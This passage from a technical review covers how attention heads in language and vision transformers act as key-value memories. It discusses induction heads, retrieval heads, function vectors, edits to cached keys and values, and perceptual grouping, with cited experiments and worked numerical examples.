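The authors mainly discuss human memory, and they think the hippocampus holds the keys and the neocortex the values. They cite an experiment by Berens and colleagues in which people learned where words had appeared. Over time, people could recall fewer of the locations, but they recalled those as precisely as before. This fits the idea that people can lose access to a memory that is still intact. An attention head with a large β would fail in a similar way, by returning the wrong value more or less whole. With a small β, it would mix the right value with others, so its errors would look like blurred content.

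### Are the tokens memories?

Hopfield's network stores patterns in its connections, where they remain from one cue to the next. An attention head's keys and values come only from the text the model is processing. Burns therefore considers it misleading to call input tokens "memories" and suggests "dynamical attractors" instead.

The objection is right about how long the items last. But an attractor is a state that repeated updates lead to, and an attention head makes only one update. Some tokens wouldn't be attractors even with repeated updates, as the pattern (1, 0.1) shows. Burns's term therefore comes from the part of the analogy that fits least well.

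The key-value account gives a better reason to keep the older word, "memory". In the definition Gershman and colleagues use, a memory stores contents with addresses and returns the contents whose addresses match a query. The contents don't have to outlast the text. A language model that generates text also literally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes this cache as a memory to which the model adds a new key-value pair at every step. The word fits BERT less well, because BERT computes all the keys, values and queries of a layer together and uses them at once.

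The definition has a cost, because it is so broad. Gershman and colleagues review a theorem by Irie and colleagues about linear layers, which multiply their input by a learned matrix. If gradient descent trained the layer, its output for an input x is

xW_0 + Σ_n (x·x_n) e_n

where W_0 is the matrix before training, x_n is the layer's input at training step n, and e_n is the correction made at that step. Every such layer is thus a key-value memory of its own training, with old inputs as keys and corrections as values. Fitting the memory formula, like fitting the kernel formula, is therefore no evidence of a lookup.

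Much of what a language model has learned lies outside its attention heads. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) showed that a feed-forward layer has almost the same form as a key-value memory but lacks the softmax. Its keys and values are learned parameters. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats attention as a short-term memory for the current text and the feed-forward layers as a long-term memory. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), the heads help to build a cue that identifies a sequence, and the feed-forward layers use it to retrieve what the model stored about that sequence in training.

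*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) uses the term differently again, treating the weight matrices of both attention and feed-forward layers as associative memories. A claim that attention "retrieves a fact" can therefore mean that the fact comes from the prompt or that it was learned in training. Changing the prompt helps to distinguish the two. If "Aunt Mary Sue" becomes "Aunt Mary Ann", a head that retrieves from the prompt should return "Ann", while an association stored in the weights could still favour "Sue".

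### Recalling a group of tokens

In the examples so far, the retrieved item was a single pattern. In *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (Kawata and Suzuki, 2026), it is a whole document within a longer context. Each token has a tag that it shares with the rest of its document and some content of its own. The query contains one document's tag, and the model must predict a number, such as a sentiment score, that depends only on that document. The theory allows infinitely long documents by treating each one as a probability distribution over token contents.

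In their construction, a feed-forward layer first turns each token's content into a list of features. Softmax attention then puts nearly all its weight on tokens whose tag matches the query, which averages each feature over the matching document. A final feed-forward layer predicts the answer from these averages. The head therefore retrieves the right document by averaging over its tokens. If half the tokens match and share the weight equally, the 0.9 count is 0.45N, so Ramsauer and colleagues would classify the head as a large metastable state even though the query matches the tag perfectly.

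Kawata and Suzuki prove that a transformer of this kind, fitted to n training examples, has an expected error of at most roughly

exp(−c (log n)^(α/(α+1)))

where c is a positive constant and α is larger when the documents' distributions are smoother. They also prove, under somewhat different assumptions, that no method can improve on this except in the constant. Learning is slow even at the best possible rate. With α = 1 and c = 1, going from 10,000 examples to 100 million reduces the error only from 0.048 to 0.014. The proof assumes that different documents' tags never have a positive dot product, so it excludes the near-ties that make retrieval hard. It also concerns the best fit to the training data, and doesn't show that gradient descent finds it.

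A small experiment tested whether training produces the tag matching. Each input had 5,000 tokens, each with a number between 0 and 1 and a tag of +1 or −1. The numbers were distributed differently for each tag. A last token gave the tag to look up. The model had one attention layer with four heads. If a head spread its weight evenly, each token would get 0.0002, and if it put all its weight on the half with one tag, those tokens would average 0.0004.

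| Head | Average weight, matching tag | Average weight, other tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.000196 | 0.000204 |
| 1 | Almost 0 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | Almost 0 |

Heads 2 and 3 attended almost entirely to tokens with the same tag as the query. Head 1 attended only to tokens with the opposite tag, so its weights depended just as strongly on the query, but it collected information from the distribution that doesn't matter for the answer. Head 0's figures are averages over 1,000 inputs, and they would look much the same if the head ignored tags or always attended to tokens tagged +1.

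When Kawata and Suzuki exchanged the query tokens between inputs, the mean squared error rose from 0.014 to 0.775. This shows that the model uses the query, but it is weaker evidence of what the model retrieves. The correct answer was a positive quantity multiplied by the query's tag, so a wrong tag reversed its sign. The error would rise steeply even in a model that had recovered the tag and little of the content. A stricter test would keep the tags fixed, replace the numbers in the matching group, and check whether the prediction changes accordingly.

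## Heads that retrieve from the context in language models

A head strictly retrieves from the prompt if changing the cue leads it to a different item and replacing that item's content changes the output to match. Many heads move useful information from earlier text without meeting both conditions.

### The induction circuit

The best-understood example of retrieval from the context needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Marlow Street" and later "Marlow" again, and each word is one token. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Street" puts its weight on the token before it and writes the identity of "Marlow" into the residual stream at "Street". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Marlow" forms a query from that word. The query matches the key at "Street", which contains the information that "Marlow" came before it, so "Street" gets most of the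 weight. The induction head's OV circuit then copies "Street", which makes it more likely as the next token. A one-layer model can't do this, because before the first attention layer the vector at "Street" contains nothing about the word before it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on word pairs it learned in training. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output has to raise that token's logit. These two requirements cover both parts of strict retrieval, the cue and the content.

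The team also made a much broader claim, that these heads might account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage grew abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the models began to make errors that such heads would be expected to cause. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

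Two things that happen at the same time may share a cause, so the team changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key before it:

new key at j = σ(α)k_j + (1 − σ(α))k_(j−1)

Here σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. The key at "Street" can now contain "Marlow" without using an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. This shows that matching on the preceding token is enough to produce the jump. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure, but the team had no ablations for its large models and called the evidence there correlational.

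*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested somewhat larger models by setting the output of all their induction heads to zero while the models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

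### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that find information in long texts. They inserted a sentence, called the needle, into an unrelated text and asked the model a question that only the needle answers. They counted a head as copying a token if the model generated that token while the head's highest attention weight was on the same token in the needle. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies 4 of 10 tokens scores 0.4. They averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

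Only about 3 to 6 per cent of the heads in each model scored above 0.1, the team's threshold for a retrieval head, while 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. The rest scored in between, so the number of retrieval heads depends heavily on the threshold. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) counts every head that scores at least 0.01.

Fine-tuning mostly preserves a model's set of retrieval heads. The retrieval scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated model families. New retrieval heads can still appear. In one of the 600-million-parameter designs in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), the average number of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7 during continued pretraining, and all the original ones remained.

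When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total, every model's score on the needle test dropped below 50. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. With only the strongest heads masked, models tended to give part of the needle. In one example, the needle recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco on a sunny day, and a partly masked model mentioned the sandwich but not the park. With more heads masked, models made up an answer. When an unmasked model made up an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, which usually acts as an attention sink.

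Masking retrieval heads also hurts performance outside the needle test. On questions about news articles too recent for the model to have learned the answers in training, it lowered F1 by 9.2 and 23.1 per cent, while masking random heads made no significant difference.

These ablations are strong evidence that models need the heads to reproduce text from the prompt. They are weaker evidence of what cue the heads use to find that text. Each text contains only one needle, so a head that attends to any out-of-place sentence could score as well as one that matches the question. An induction head could also score well once the model has started its answer, because after "eat a" it would find "sandwich" by matching the words just generated. Putting two needles in the same text and changing only the question would test whether the question determines what the heads find.

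The active heads also change during an answer, which a single average score per head doesn't show. In Llama 2 7B, Wu and colleagues found 12 heads that copied at least one token in every test, while weaker ones copied only certain phrases. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) tracks which heads are active from one generated token to the next, and reports that other heads can't replace the ones active at a given step.

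### Relevant text that the model doesn't copy

The retrieval score misses heads that help a model use the needle without copying it, as when the model answers "yes" to whether the needle recommends eating outdoors. It can also miss copying, because it counts only the token with the most weight. A head with 0.6 of its weight on a sink and 0.4 on the right word scores zero for that word, even though nearly all of the head's output comes from it.

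In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) scored heads by the weight that the question's tokens give to the relevant passages, regardless of what the model writes next. For each token in the question, they added up the head's weights on all the tokens in those passages, then averaged these sums over the question's tokens. They used 70 examples from LongMemEval, a test of memory in long conversations with a chatbot.

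In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the 32 heads ranked highest by the new score were also in the top 32 by the copy score. Masking the new set made the model fail the needle test almost completely, whereas masking the top 32 by copy score did much less harm. This is surprising because the copy score is derived from the needle test. One possible reason is that a model must locate the needle before it can copy it, and that the heads ranked highest by the new score do the locating.

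The team also ranked passages by the heads' attention, and compared ways of choosing 16 heads. The second column gives results on BEIR, a collection of search tasks from many fields, with the passages in random order.

| Heads whose attention ranks the passages | LongMemEval (recall) | BEIR (ranking quality) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 37.5 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 42.8 |
| Top 16 by copy score, needle tests | 81.5 | 43.4 |
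| Top 16 by query-focused score, needle tests | 83.4 | 46.8 |
| Top 16 by query-focused score, LongMemEval | 85.6 | 47.1 |

On BEIR, nearly all the improvement over the copy score comes from the new way of scoring, and on LongMemEval about half comes from using more realistic examples.

The rankings show that these heads' weights depend on the question, which is the half of strict retrieval that the needle test doesn't establish. They don't show what the heads return, because the score ignores values and the OV circuit. *DySCO* (2026), which builds on these heads, describes them as performing "semantic context lookup", but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand the mechanism.

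A model can also find the right passage but fail to use it. On CLIPPER, where models check claims about books, the five chapters ranked highest by a 3-billion-parameter Llama included 94.6 per cent of the relevant ones, compared with 98.2 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. When each model then judged the claims from those chapters, the smaller one scored 24.4 and the larger one 74.1.

### Training against a masked copy

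If a model's answers get worse in a particular way without its retrieval heads, those worse answers might be useful in training. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, gave ordinary user requests to a model and to a copy with its retrieval heads masked. They then trained the model to prefer its own answers to the masked copy's. The requests averaged only 64 tokens, but the team tested the results on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks. These are the average scores at 128,000 tokens:

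| Source of the rejected answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 45.51 |
| Non-retrieval heads masked | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Any heads masked at random | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Retrieval heads masked | 48.68 | 45.62 |

For Llama, masking other heads produced about a third of the gain from masking retrieval heads, so the rest seems to depend on which heads the team masked. Llama's summarisation score rose by 5.6 points with retrieval heads masked, but by 6.8 with other heads masked. Its score for re-ranking passages rose by 4.4 points with retrieval heads masked and fell in both controls. Re-ranking requires the model to refer back to particular passages, so one would expect retrieval heads to matter there.

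The evidence from Qwen3 is weaker, since masking heads at random worked slightly better at this length. At all four shorter lengths, though, random masking did worse than no training. Ma and Okazaki point out that copying in Qwen3 is less concentrated in a few heads, so the remaining heads can make up for the masked ones and the two sets of answers differ less. The explanation is reasonable, but it comes from comparing only four models.

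In Llama, training also raised the average retrieval score by 0.051 in the masked heads and by 0.001 in the others. The experiment shows that the heads have a distinctive effect on long-context answers and that training can strengthen their copying, but it doesn't test how they find what they copy.

### Heads that carry a task

A prompt can give a model several words paired with their opposites, then a new word. The correct answer often isn't in the prompt, so no head can copy it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found heads that instead carry a description of the task.

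To find the heads that carry information about a task, the team averaged each head's output at the end of many prompts for that task. They then gave the model prompts with the answers shuffled among the examples, so that the task was no longer clear, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If the correct answer became more probable, the head carried that information. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they added up the averages of the ten heads with the largest effects and called the sum a function vector.

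In prompts with no examples, adding this vector to the residual stream raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These averages count only questions that the model answers correctly after ten ordinary examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With the vector added, GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with an antonym of x 55 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent without it.

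One of the six tasks is to name a country's capital. The vector is an average over prompts about many countries, so it can't contain the capital of the country in the question. The model must get the capital from its parameters, and the vector only makes it do so. Todd and colleagues found that the vector has much less effect when added at late layers, which suggests that later layers have to process it.

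The ten heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. On an attention map they look much like heads that copy those answers, so a description based on the attention weights alone would again be wrong. The intervention shows that the heads move information about the task. This isn't retrieval in the strict sense, because they don't write the content of any one item in the prompt.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Google's Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples.

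Function vectors also complicate the broader claim about induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2 per cent of heads by each score did not overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by only 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the two scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads.

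Removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well on new tasks as they did after losing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads made the models much worse at these tasks.

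With Olsson and colleagues' measure, the advantage at the 500th token, removing induction heads instead had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Both teams wrote about "in-context learning", but they measured different things. Induction heads help a model predict repeated text, and function-vector heads help it perform a task from examples.

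Yin and Steinhardt also saw some heads change from induction heads to function-vector heads during training, but none change in the other direction. They speculate that copying makes the more abstract mechanism easier to learn.

### Facts from the prompt and facts from training

When Wu and colleagues masked all the retrieval heads in the San Francisco example, the model recommended visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. This is a sensible answer for a model trained on a lot of text about the city, and it suggests that the model can still recall what it learned in training when it can't retrieve the sentence from its prompt.

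The team then tested Mistral 7B on MMLU and on two sets of multi-step problems. Masking retrieval heads made little difference when the model had to answer immediately, but did much more harm when it wrote out its reasoning first, apparently because the model lost track of details in the question. The team suggests that the immediate answers come mainly from knowledge in the feed-forward layers.

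That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the sets, GSM8K, consists of school arithmetic problems. Even an answer given without working depends on the numbers in the question, so some heads must have moved information about them. Perhaps heads that don't copy can do this, or perhaps the model gets so few of these problems right without working that masking could not lower its accuracy much. A model has to move information about "France" to the position where it answers even when it names the capital from memory. A small effect from masking retrieval heads therefore shows that the model didn't need to copy text from the prompt, but it may still have needed attention.

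The term "retrieval head" can also cover heads that don't retrieve from the context, which makes the two kinds easy to confuse. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) calls a head a retrieval head for a prompt if the correct answer is among the ten words that best match the head's output. The answer needn't appear in the prompt, so the head may be passing on a fact that an earlier feed-forward layer supplied.

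In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) describe feed-forward layers as stores of knowledge and attention layers as possible "knowledge retrievers". They trained a separate translator for each head in GPT-2 small to turn the head's output into words. They trained each translator to match the model's final prediction, so it may learn to guess that prediction from clues that the model itself doesn't use. They left causal tests to later work.

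### Changing the stored keys and values

The most direct evidence for strict retrieval comes from *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026). The researchers asked 11 open models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, questions about short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". The larger models still answered correctly when the names were random three-letter strings, so they weren't relying on anything they had learned about the names.

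The team treats the keys and values that a model computes from the prompt as a memory, and edits its entries. They propose that the model answers "Who is Beth's mother?" in three steps. It uses Beth's name to find her role in the family, works out which role is her mother's, and then finds the name that belongs to that role. In the first step, the keys need to contain names so that the model can match "Beth", but the values need only contain roles. In the last step, the keys contain roles and the values contain names.

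To test this, the team removed names from some keys and values by replacing each one with its average over prompts with different names. The models still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of the first half of the memory and the values of the second half, but they failed with the opposite arrangement. The team then removed names from as many of the remaining entries as it could without changing the answers, which left a small set of keys and values spread over many layers.

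Next, they changed what the memory returns by replacing the values that supply the name "Alice" for her role with the matching values from a prompt about Daisy and her daughter Eve. They left all the keys unchanged. The model now answered "Daisy" when asked for Beth's mother, but it still answered "Beth" when asked for Alice's daughter, because that question uses "Alice" as a cue and the keys that match it hadn't changed. No consistent family tree fits both answers. If the edit had replaced Alice with Daisy throughout the model's representation of the family, the second answer should have changed too.

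Both conditions for strict retrieval hold here. Different questions lead to different entries, and replacing an entry's content changes the answer to match. The models also don't seem to find the entries by their place in the text, because scrambling the position information hardly affected the answers. Similar edits worked in the other models and with other relations, such as comparing ages.

The first step returns a role, which is not a word in the prompt. The step would therefore add nothing to the copy scores of the heads involved, although it fits the definition of retrieval better than most copying does. The interventions change keys and values but let the model compute its own attention weights, so they don't show whether any single head selects one entry sharply or several heads each supply part of the name. The prompts also describe only three people, while a novel with dozens of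 characters would have many more keys competing for the same query.

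## Grouping and selection in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, a head's weights determine which patches of the image it combines. A common view is that heads combine patches that belong together, such as the patches of one dog. Psychologists call this perceptual grouping. The Gestalt psychologists, who studied why people see whole objects instead of separate parts, listed principles behind it, including similarity, proximity and symmetry. A head that groups patches would both select a region and average the patches within it, so it would fit two of the earlier descriptions.

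### The case for similarity grouping

In *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue that heads group similar patches and don't do what attention does in human vision. They start from relaxation labelling, an older computer vision method that gives each part of an image a tentative label and repeatedly adjusts the labels to fit those nearby. A grey patch that could be sea or sky becomes "sea" if the patches around it look like sea. In a transformer, a patch's vector takes the place of the label, and the dot product of query and key measures how well two patches fit together. Each attention layer makes one adjustment, while relaxation labelling usually makes several.

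Mehrani and Tsotsos also argue that what people notice in a scene depends partly on their goals, through signals that travel from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones. A vision transformer processes an image in a single pass, so later layers cannot affect earlier ones. They conclude that these models could have at most a bottom-up form of attention, in which an item stands out because it differs from its surroundings.

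To measure grouping, they tested 11 trained models from five families (ViT, DeiT, BEiT, Swin and CvT), with 5 to 86 million parameters. Each test image had four rows of shapes, and the rows alternated between two groups that differed in one property, such as hue, size or orientation. There were 1,800 images in all. The researchers recorded what each attention layer adds to the residual stream and scaled each dimension of this output to lie between 0 and 1. If A₁ and A₂ are the average outputs at the two groups of shapes, the grouping index for that dimension is

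|A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

Mehrani and Tsotsos found an average index above 0.2 for every property in every layer of the standard ViT. For hue, it was above 0.6 in the first layer. An index of 0.2 means that one group's average is 1.5 times the other's, and 0.6 means that it is four times as large. With a few exceptions, the layers of the other models also had indices clearly above zero.

The index can be high even when no grouping takes place. If every patch attended only to itself, red and blue patches would still produce different outputs because their values differ, so the index would be positive even though no patch had received anything from another. The index would be zero if every patch averaged equally over the whole image. The experiment therefore rules out completely uniform mixing, but doesn't show that patches attend to similar patches. A better test would measure whether the patches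 within a group become more alike from one layer to the next.

Mehrani and Tsotsos also divided the larger of the two group averages by the average for the background. In the standard ViT, this ratio was above 1 in every layer but fell steeply with depth, so the attention output distinguished the shapes from the background less and less. They connect this decline with Park and Kim's 2022 report that self-attention smooths a model's feature maps.

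Averaging can be expected to smooth patch values, but smoothing can occur with or without grouping. Suppose two patches of an object have values of 1.0 and 0.8, and a background patch has a value of 0. If each object patch gives 0.45 of its weight to itself, 0.45 to the other object patch and 0.1 to the background, and the OV circuit copies values unchanged, the head adds 0.81 to both object patches. They become 1.81 and 1.61, so the difference between them is still 0.2 but has fallen from 22 to 12 per cent of their average. If the background patch gives 0.8 of its weight to itself and 0.1 to each object patch, it rises only to 0.18, so the head groups the object patches and keeps them distinct from the background. A head that weights all patches equally also smooths the values, but it doesn't group the patches. It adds 0.6 to all three, giving 1.6, 1.4 and 0.6, which puts the background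 at 40 per cent of the object's average.

### Finding the odd item

A model could group similar patches and still make unusual items stand out, so Mehrani and Tsotsos tested separately whether unusual items stand out. They used 2,514 artificial images, each with a 7-by-7 grid of items in which one differed in colour, orientation or size, a difference people notice almost immediately.

For each layer, the researchers averaged the attention output over all its dimensions to get one number per location. They checked the location with the highest number, masked it if it wasn't the odd item, and went on to the next highest. In the standard ViT, checking patches at random would find the item in about 6 per cent of images after 15 checks and 40 per cent after 100. In most layers, the attention output did worse than random checking. The residual stream after the attention layer did better, especially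 when the odd item differed in colour.

Mehrani and Tsotsos repeated the test on 2,001 photographs that each show a group of similar objects and one that differs. If the odd object stands out, its peak value should be higher than the other objects'. It was lower in every layer of every model, except some later layers of two BEiT models. Convolutional networks apply the same filters across an image and have no attention heads. The best result the researchers cite for convolutional networks built to predict what stands out was a peak 1.4 times as high as the other objects'.

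This is good evidence that the average size of the attention output doesn't indicate what stands out, but weaker evidence that the attention layers don't distinguish odd items from the rest. If an odd item raises one dimension of the output by 1 and lowers another by 1, the average doesn't change, but a later layer can still use the difference. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because most of the transformers were trained to classify images, a task that does little to reward marking the odd item in a group. The lack of feedback is a firmer difference from human vision, since it follows from the architecture and doesn't depend on how one measures salience.

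### What the query–key matrix matches

Mehrani and Tsotsos treat the dot product of query and key as a measure of similarity, but because W_Q and W_K differ, a patch can match others that look nothing like it. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) examines how much this happens in 16 models from six families.

They began with the same 2,001 photographs but looked at attention weights instead of outputs. In each photograph they chose one patch on the odd object and another on one of the rest, and measured how much of each patch's weight went to objects of its own kind, to objects of the other kind and to the background. In most models, early layers favoured objects of the same kind, and the share going to the background or to different objects grew in later layers.

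These shares could change for reasons unrelated to similarity. A patch's neighbours usually lie on the same object, so a head that attends to nearby positions will appear to group. The background often fills much of a photograph, so its share rises whenever the weights become flatter or a background patch acts as a sink. Pan and colleagues therefore also analysed the learned matrices without using any images.

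They used singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts. For the combined query–key matrix W_QK, each part (or mode) has two directions, u_n and v_n, and a strength σ_n. Leaving out bias terms and the division by √d, the score that patch i gives to patch j is

Σ_n σ_n (x_i·u_n)(x_j·v_n)

where x_i and x_j are the vectors that the attention layer receives for the two patches. A mode raises the score when the querying patch contains u_n and the other patch contains v_n. If u_n and v_n point in the same direction, the mode matches patches that share a feature. If they are perpendicular, it matches patches with one feature to patches with a different one.

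For example, suppose a patch's vector has only two numbers, the first for "fish" and the second for "water". In one head, the first mode has u₁ = v₁ = (1, 0) and the second has u₂ = v₂ = (0, 1), both with strength 3. A fish patch, (1, 0), gives a score of 3 to other fish patches and 0 to water patches. In a second head, v₁ and v₂ are exchanged, so a fish patch gives 3 to water patches and 0 to other fish patches. The second head may help the model identify the kind of scene, but it doesn't group similar patches.

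Pan and colleagues scored each head by taking the cosine similarity of u_n and v_n in each mode and averaging over the modes, weighted by their strength. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A head with one mode of strength 3 and similarity 0.9, and another of strength 1 and similarity −0.1, would score (2.7 − 0.1)/4, or 0.65. The example's grouping head scores 1, and the head with the exchanged directions scores 0.

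The average was high in the early layers and tended to fall with depth, reaching zero in some middle layers of some models. It rose again in the last few layers of the DINO and DeiT models, the largest ViTs, and SimMIM, which learns by predicting the pixels of hidden patches. After further training to classify images, SimMIM lost the late rise and behaved like most other classifiers. Pan and colleagues suggest that filling in hidden patches requires neighbouring patches to be consistent, while classification benefits from gathering evidence from different parts of a scene. The SimMIM comparison supports this explanation because the architecture is the same before and after the extra training, but it covers only one model.

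Similarity grouping describes the early layers of many vision transformers reasonably well, but fails as a general description of self-attention. Some modes in later layers connect related but different objects, different parts of one object, or an object and its background. Pan and colleagues call this contextualisation.

The summary number counts a strong mode heavily even if few real patches contain the features that the mode matches. It also does not separate content from position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the two by splitting each patch's vector into a position part and a content part before decomposing the query–key matrix. This distinguishes modes that match patches because they are close together from modes that match them because they are alike.

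The query–key matrix also doesn't show what a head does with the patches it finds. In the smoothing example, the grouping head added 0.81 to both object patches. If its OV circuit reversed the sign, the head would subtract 0.81 instead, leaving 0.19 and −0.01. The attention weights would be the same, but the head would remove what the two patches have in common and keep the difference. Pan and colleagues mention a similar effect in the visual cortex, where a neuron responds less to a stimulus when the surroundings resemble it. Establishing that a head groups patches therefore requires examining both the QK and OV circuits.

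### Comparing models with human grouping

Psychologists have proposed that people group an object's parts by spreading attention through it from a starting point. In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023) tested whether the features of vision transformers could guide this process. They showed 72 students photographs with two dots, one always at the centre, and asked whether the dots were on the same object. The final data covered 255 photographs with four dot placements each, or 1,020 trials.

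The students were right 90 per cent of the time. They answered faster when the dots were on the same object, and faster still when those dots were close together. When the dots were on different objects, distance made little difference. One would expect this if attention spreads through the first object and reaches nearby parts sooner.

The team then wrote an algorithm that grows a region outward from the central dot's patch. At each step, it adds adjoining patches whose average similarity to the patches already in the region is above a threshold, which falls over time. The predicted reaction time is the number of steps the region takes to reach the second dot, or 21 if it doesn't get there within 20 steps.

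The best version used queries from the last layer of DINOv2, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.25 with people's average reaction times. Versions that used two convolutional networks reached only 0.10 and 0.12. For dots on the same object, the algorithm reproduced people's faster answers and the effect of distance. But it also predicted an effect of distance for dots on different objects, which people didn't show.

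This is at most indirect evidence about attention heads. The algorithm compares queries with queries, keys with keys or values with values, while a head compares queries with keys. The step-by-step spreading also happens in the researchers' code rather than in the model. A vision transformer puts every image through the same number of layers, so it takes no longer when the dots are further apart.

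In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) dropped the spreading algorithm. They trained a small network to predict human reaction times from the last-layer vectors of the two dots' patches, and tested it on held-out trials. The study has the same numbers of participants and trials as the earlier one, so it probably analyses the same data.

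When the team split the participants into two halves, the halves' average times had a correlation of only 0.42. The last column of this table shows each model's correlation divided by that figure, so 1 would mean the model predicts people's times as well as other people's times do. The accuracy column comes from a separate network, trained on about 30,000 other examples to answer the same-or-different question.

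| Model | How it learned | Accuracy on the dot task | Match with human reaction times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3, transformer | Without labels | 91.9% | 0.83 |
| DINOv2, transformer | Without labels | 89.0% | 0.77 |
| DINOv3, convolutional | Copying a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% | 0.76 |
| MAE, transformer | Reconstructing hidden patches | 80.7% | 0.74 |
| DINO, transformer | Without labels | 76.5% | 0.71 |
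| Transformer, larger dataset | Labelled images | 72.2% | 0.59 |
| Transformer, smaller dataset | Labelled images | 70.6% | 0.59 |
| Convolutional, larger dataset | Labelled images | 67.4% | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, smaller dataset | Labelled images | 60.0% | 0.47 |

The third row matters most for the question of mechanism, because its network has no attention heads yet predicts human reaction times better than four of the six transformers in the table and almost as well as DINOv2. The network learned from a transformer, so attention may have helped produce the features it copied, but it computes them with convolutions. A model can therefore match human grouping closely without self-attention, so a good match is not evidence that a transformer's heads work like human attention.

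Adeli and colleagues explain part of what makes a model match human times better. Across the nine models, the match was closely related to how reliably the patches most similar to the central dot's patch lay on the same object (a rank correlation of 0.95). To test this, they retrained the last block of four models that had learned from labelled images to reproduce DINOv3's Gram matrix, a table of the similarities between all pairs of patches in an image. This raised the two transformers' match with human times from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70. Training them instead to copy DINOv3's class token, which summarises the whole image, gave 0.59 and 0.58.

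This is strong evidence that the pattern of similarity between patches affects how well a model's features predict human grouping. It doesn't show what produces the pattern, because the retrained block also contains a feed-forward layer, and the two convolutional networks also improved, though less. The 12 heads in DINOv3's last layer separated objects from their surroundings about equally well, so there was no sign of a head specialized for grouping. Neither study changed the attention weights. A future experiment could stop patches on the same object from attending to each other in particular layers, then check whether their vectors still become similar and still predict reaction times.

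### Heads that favour opposite completions

Grouping by similarity doesn't determine which side of an outline is the object. People tend to see convex regions, which have no inward notches, as the object. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, looked for attention heads that produce a similar preference in BEiT. This model learns to fill in hidden patches by predicting visual tokens from a fixed set, much as a language model predicts the next word.

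One experiment tested BEiT on 10,000 black-and-white images of a dart, a four-sided shape with a notch, with the patches in the notch hidden. BEiT usually filled those patches with black, which completed a triangle, rather than with white, which would have restored the dart.

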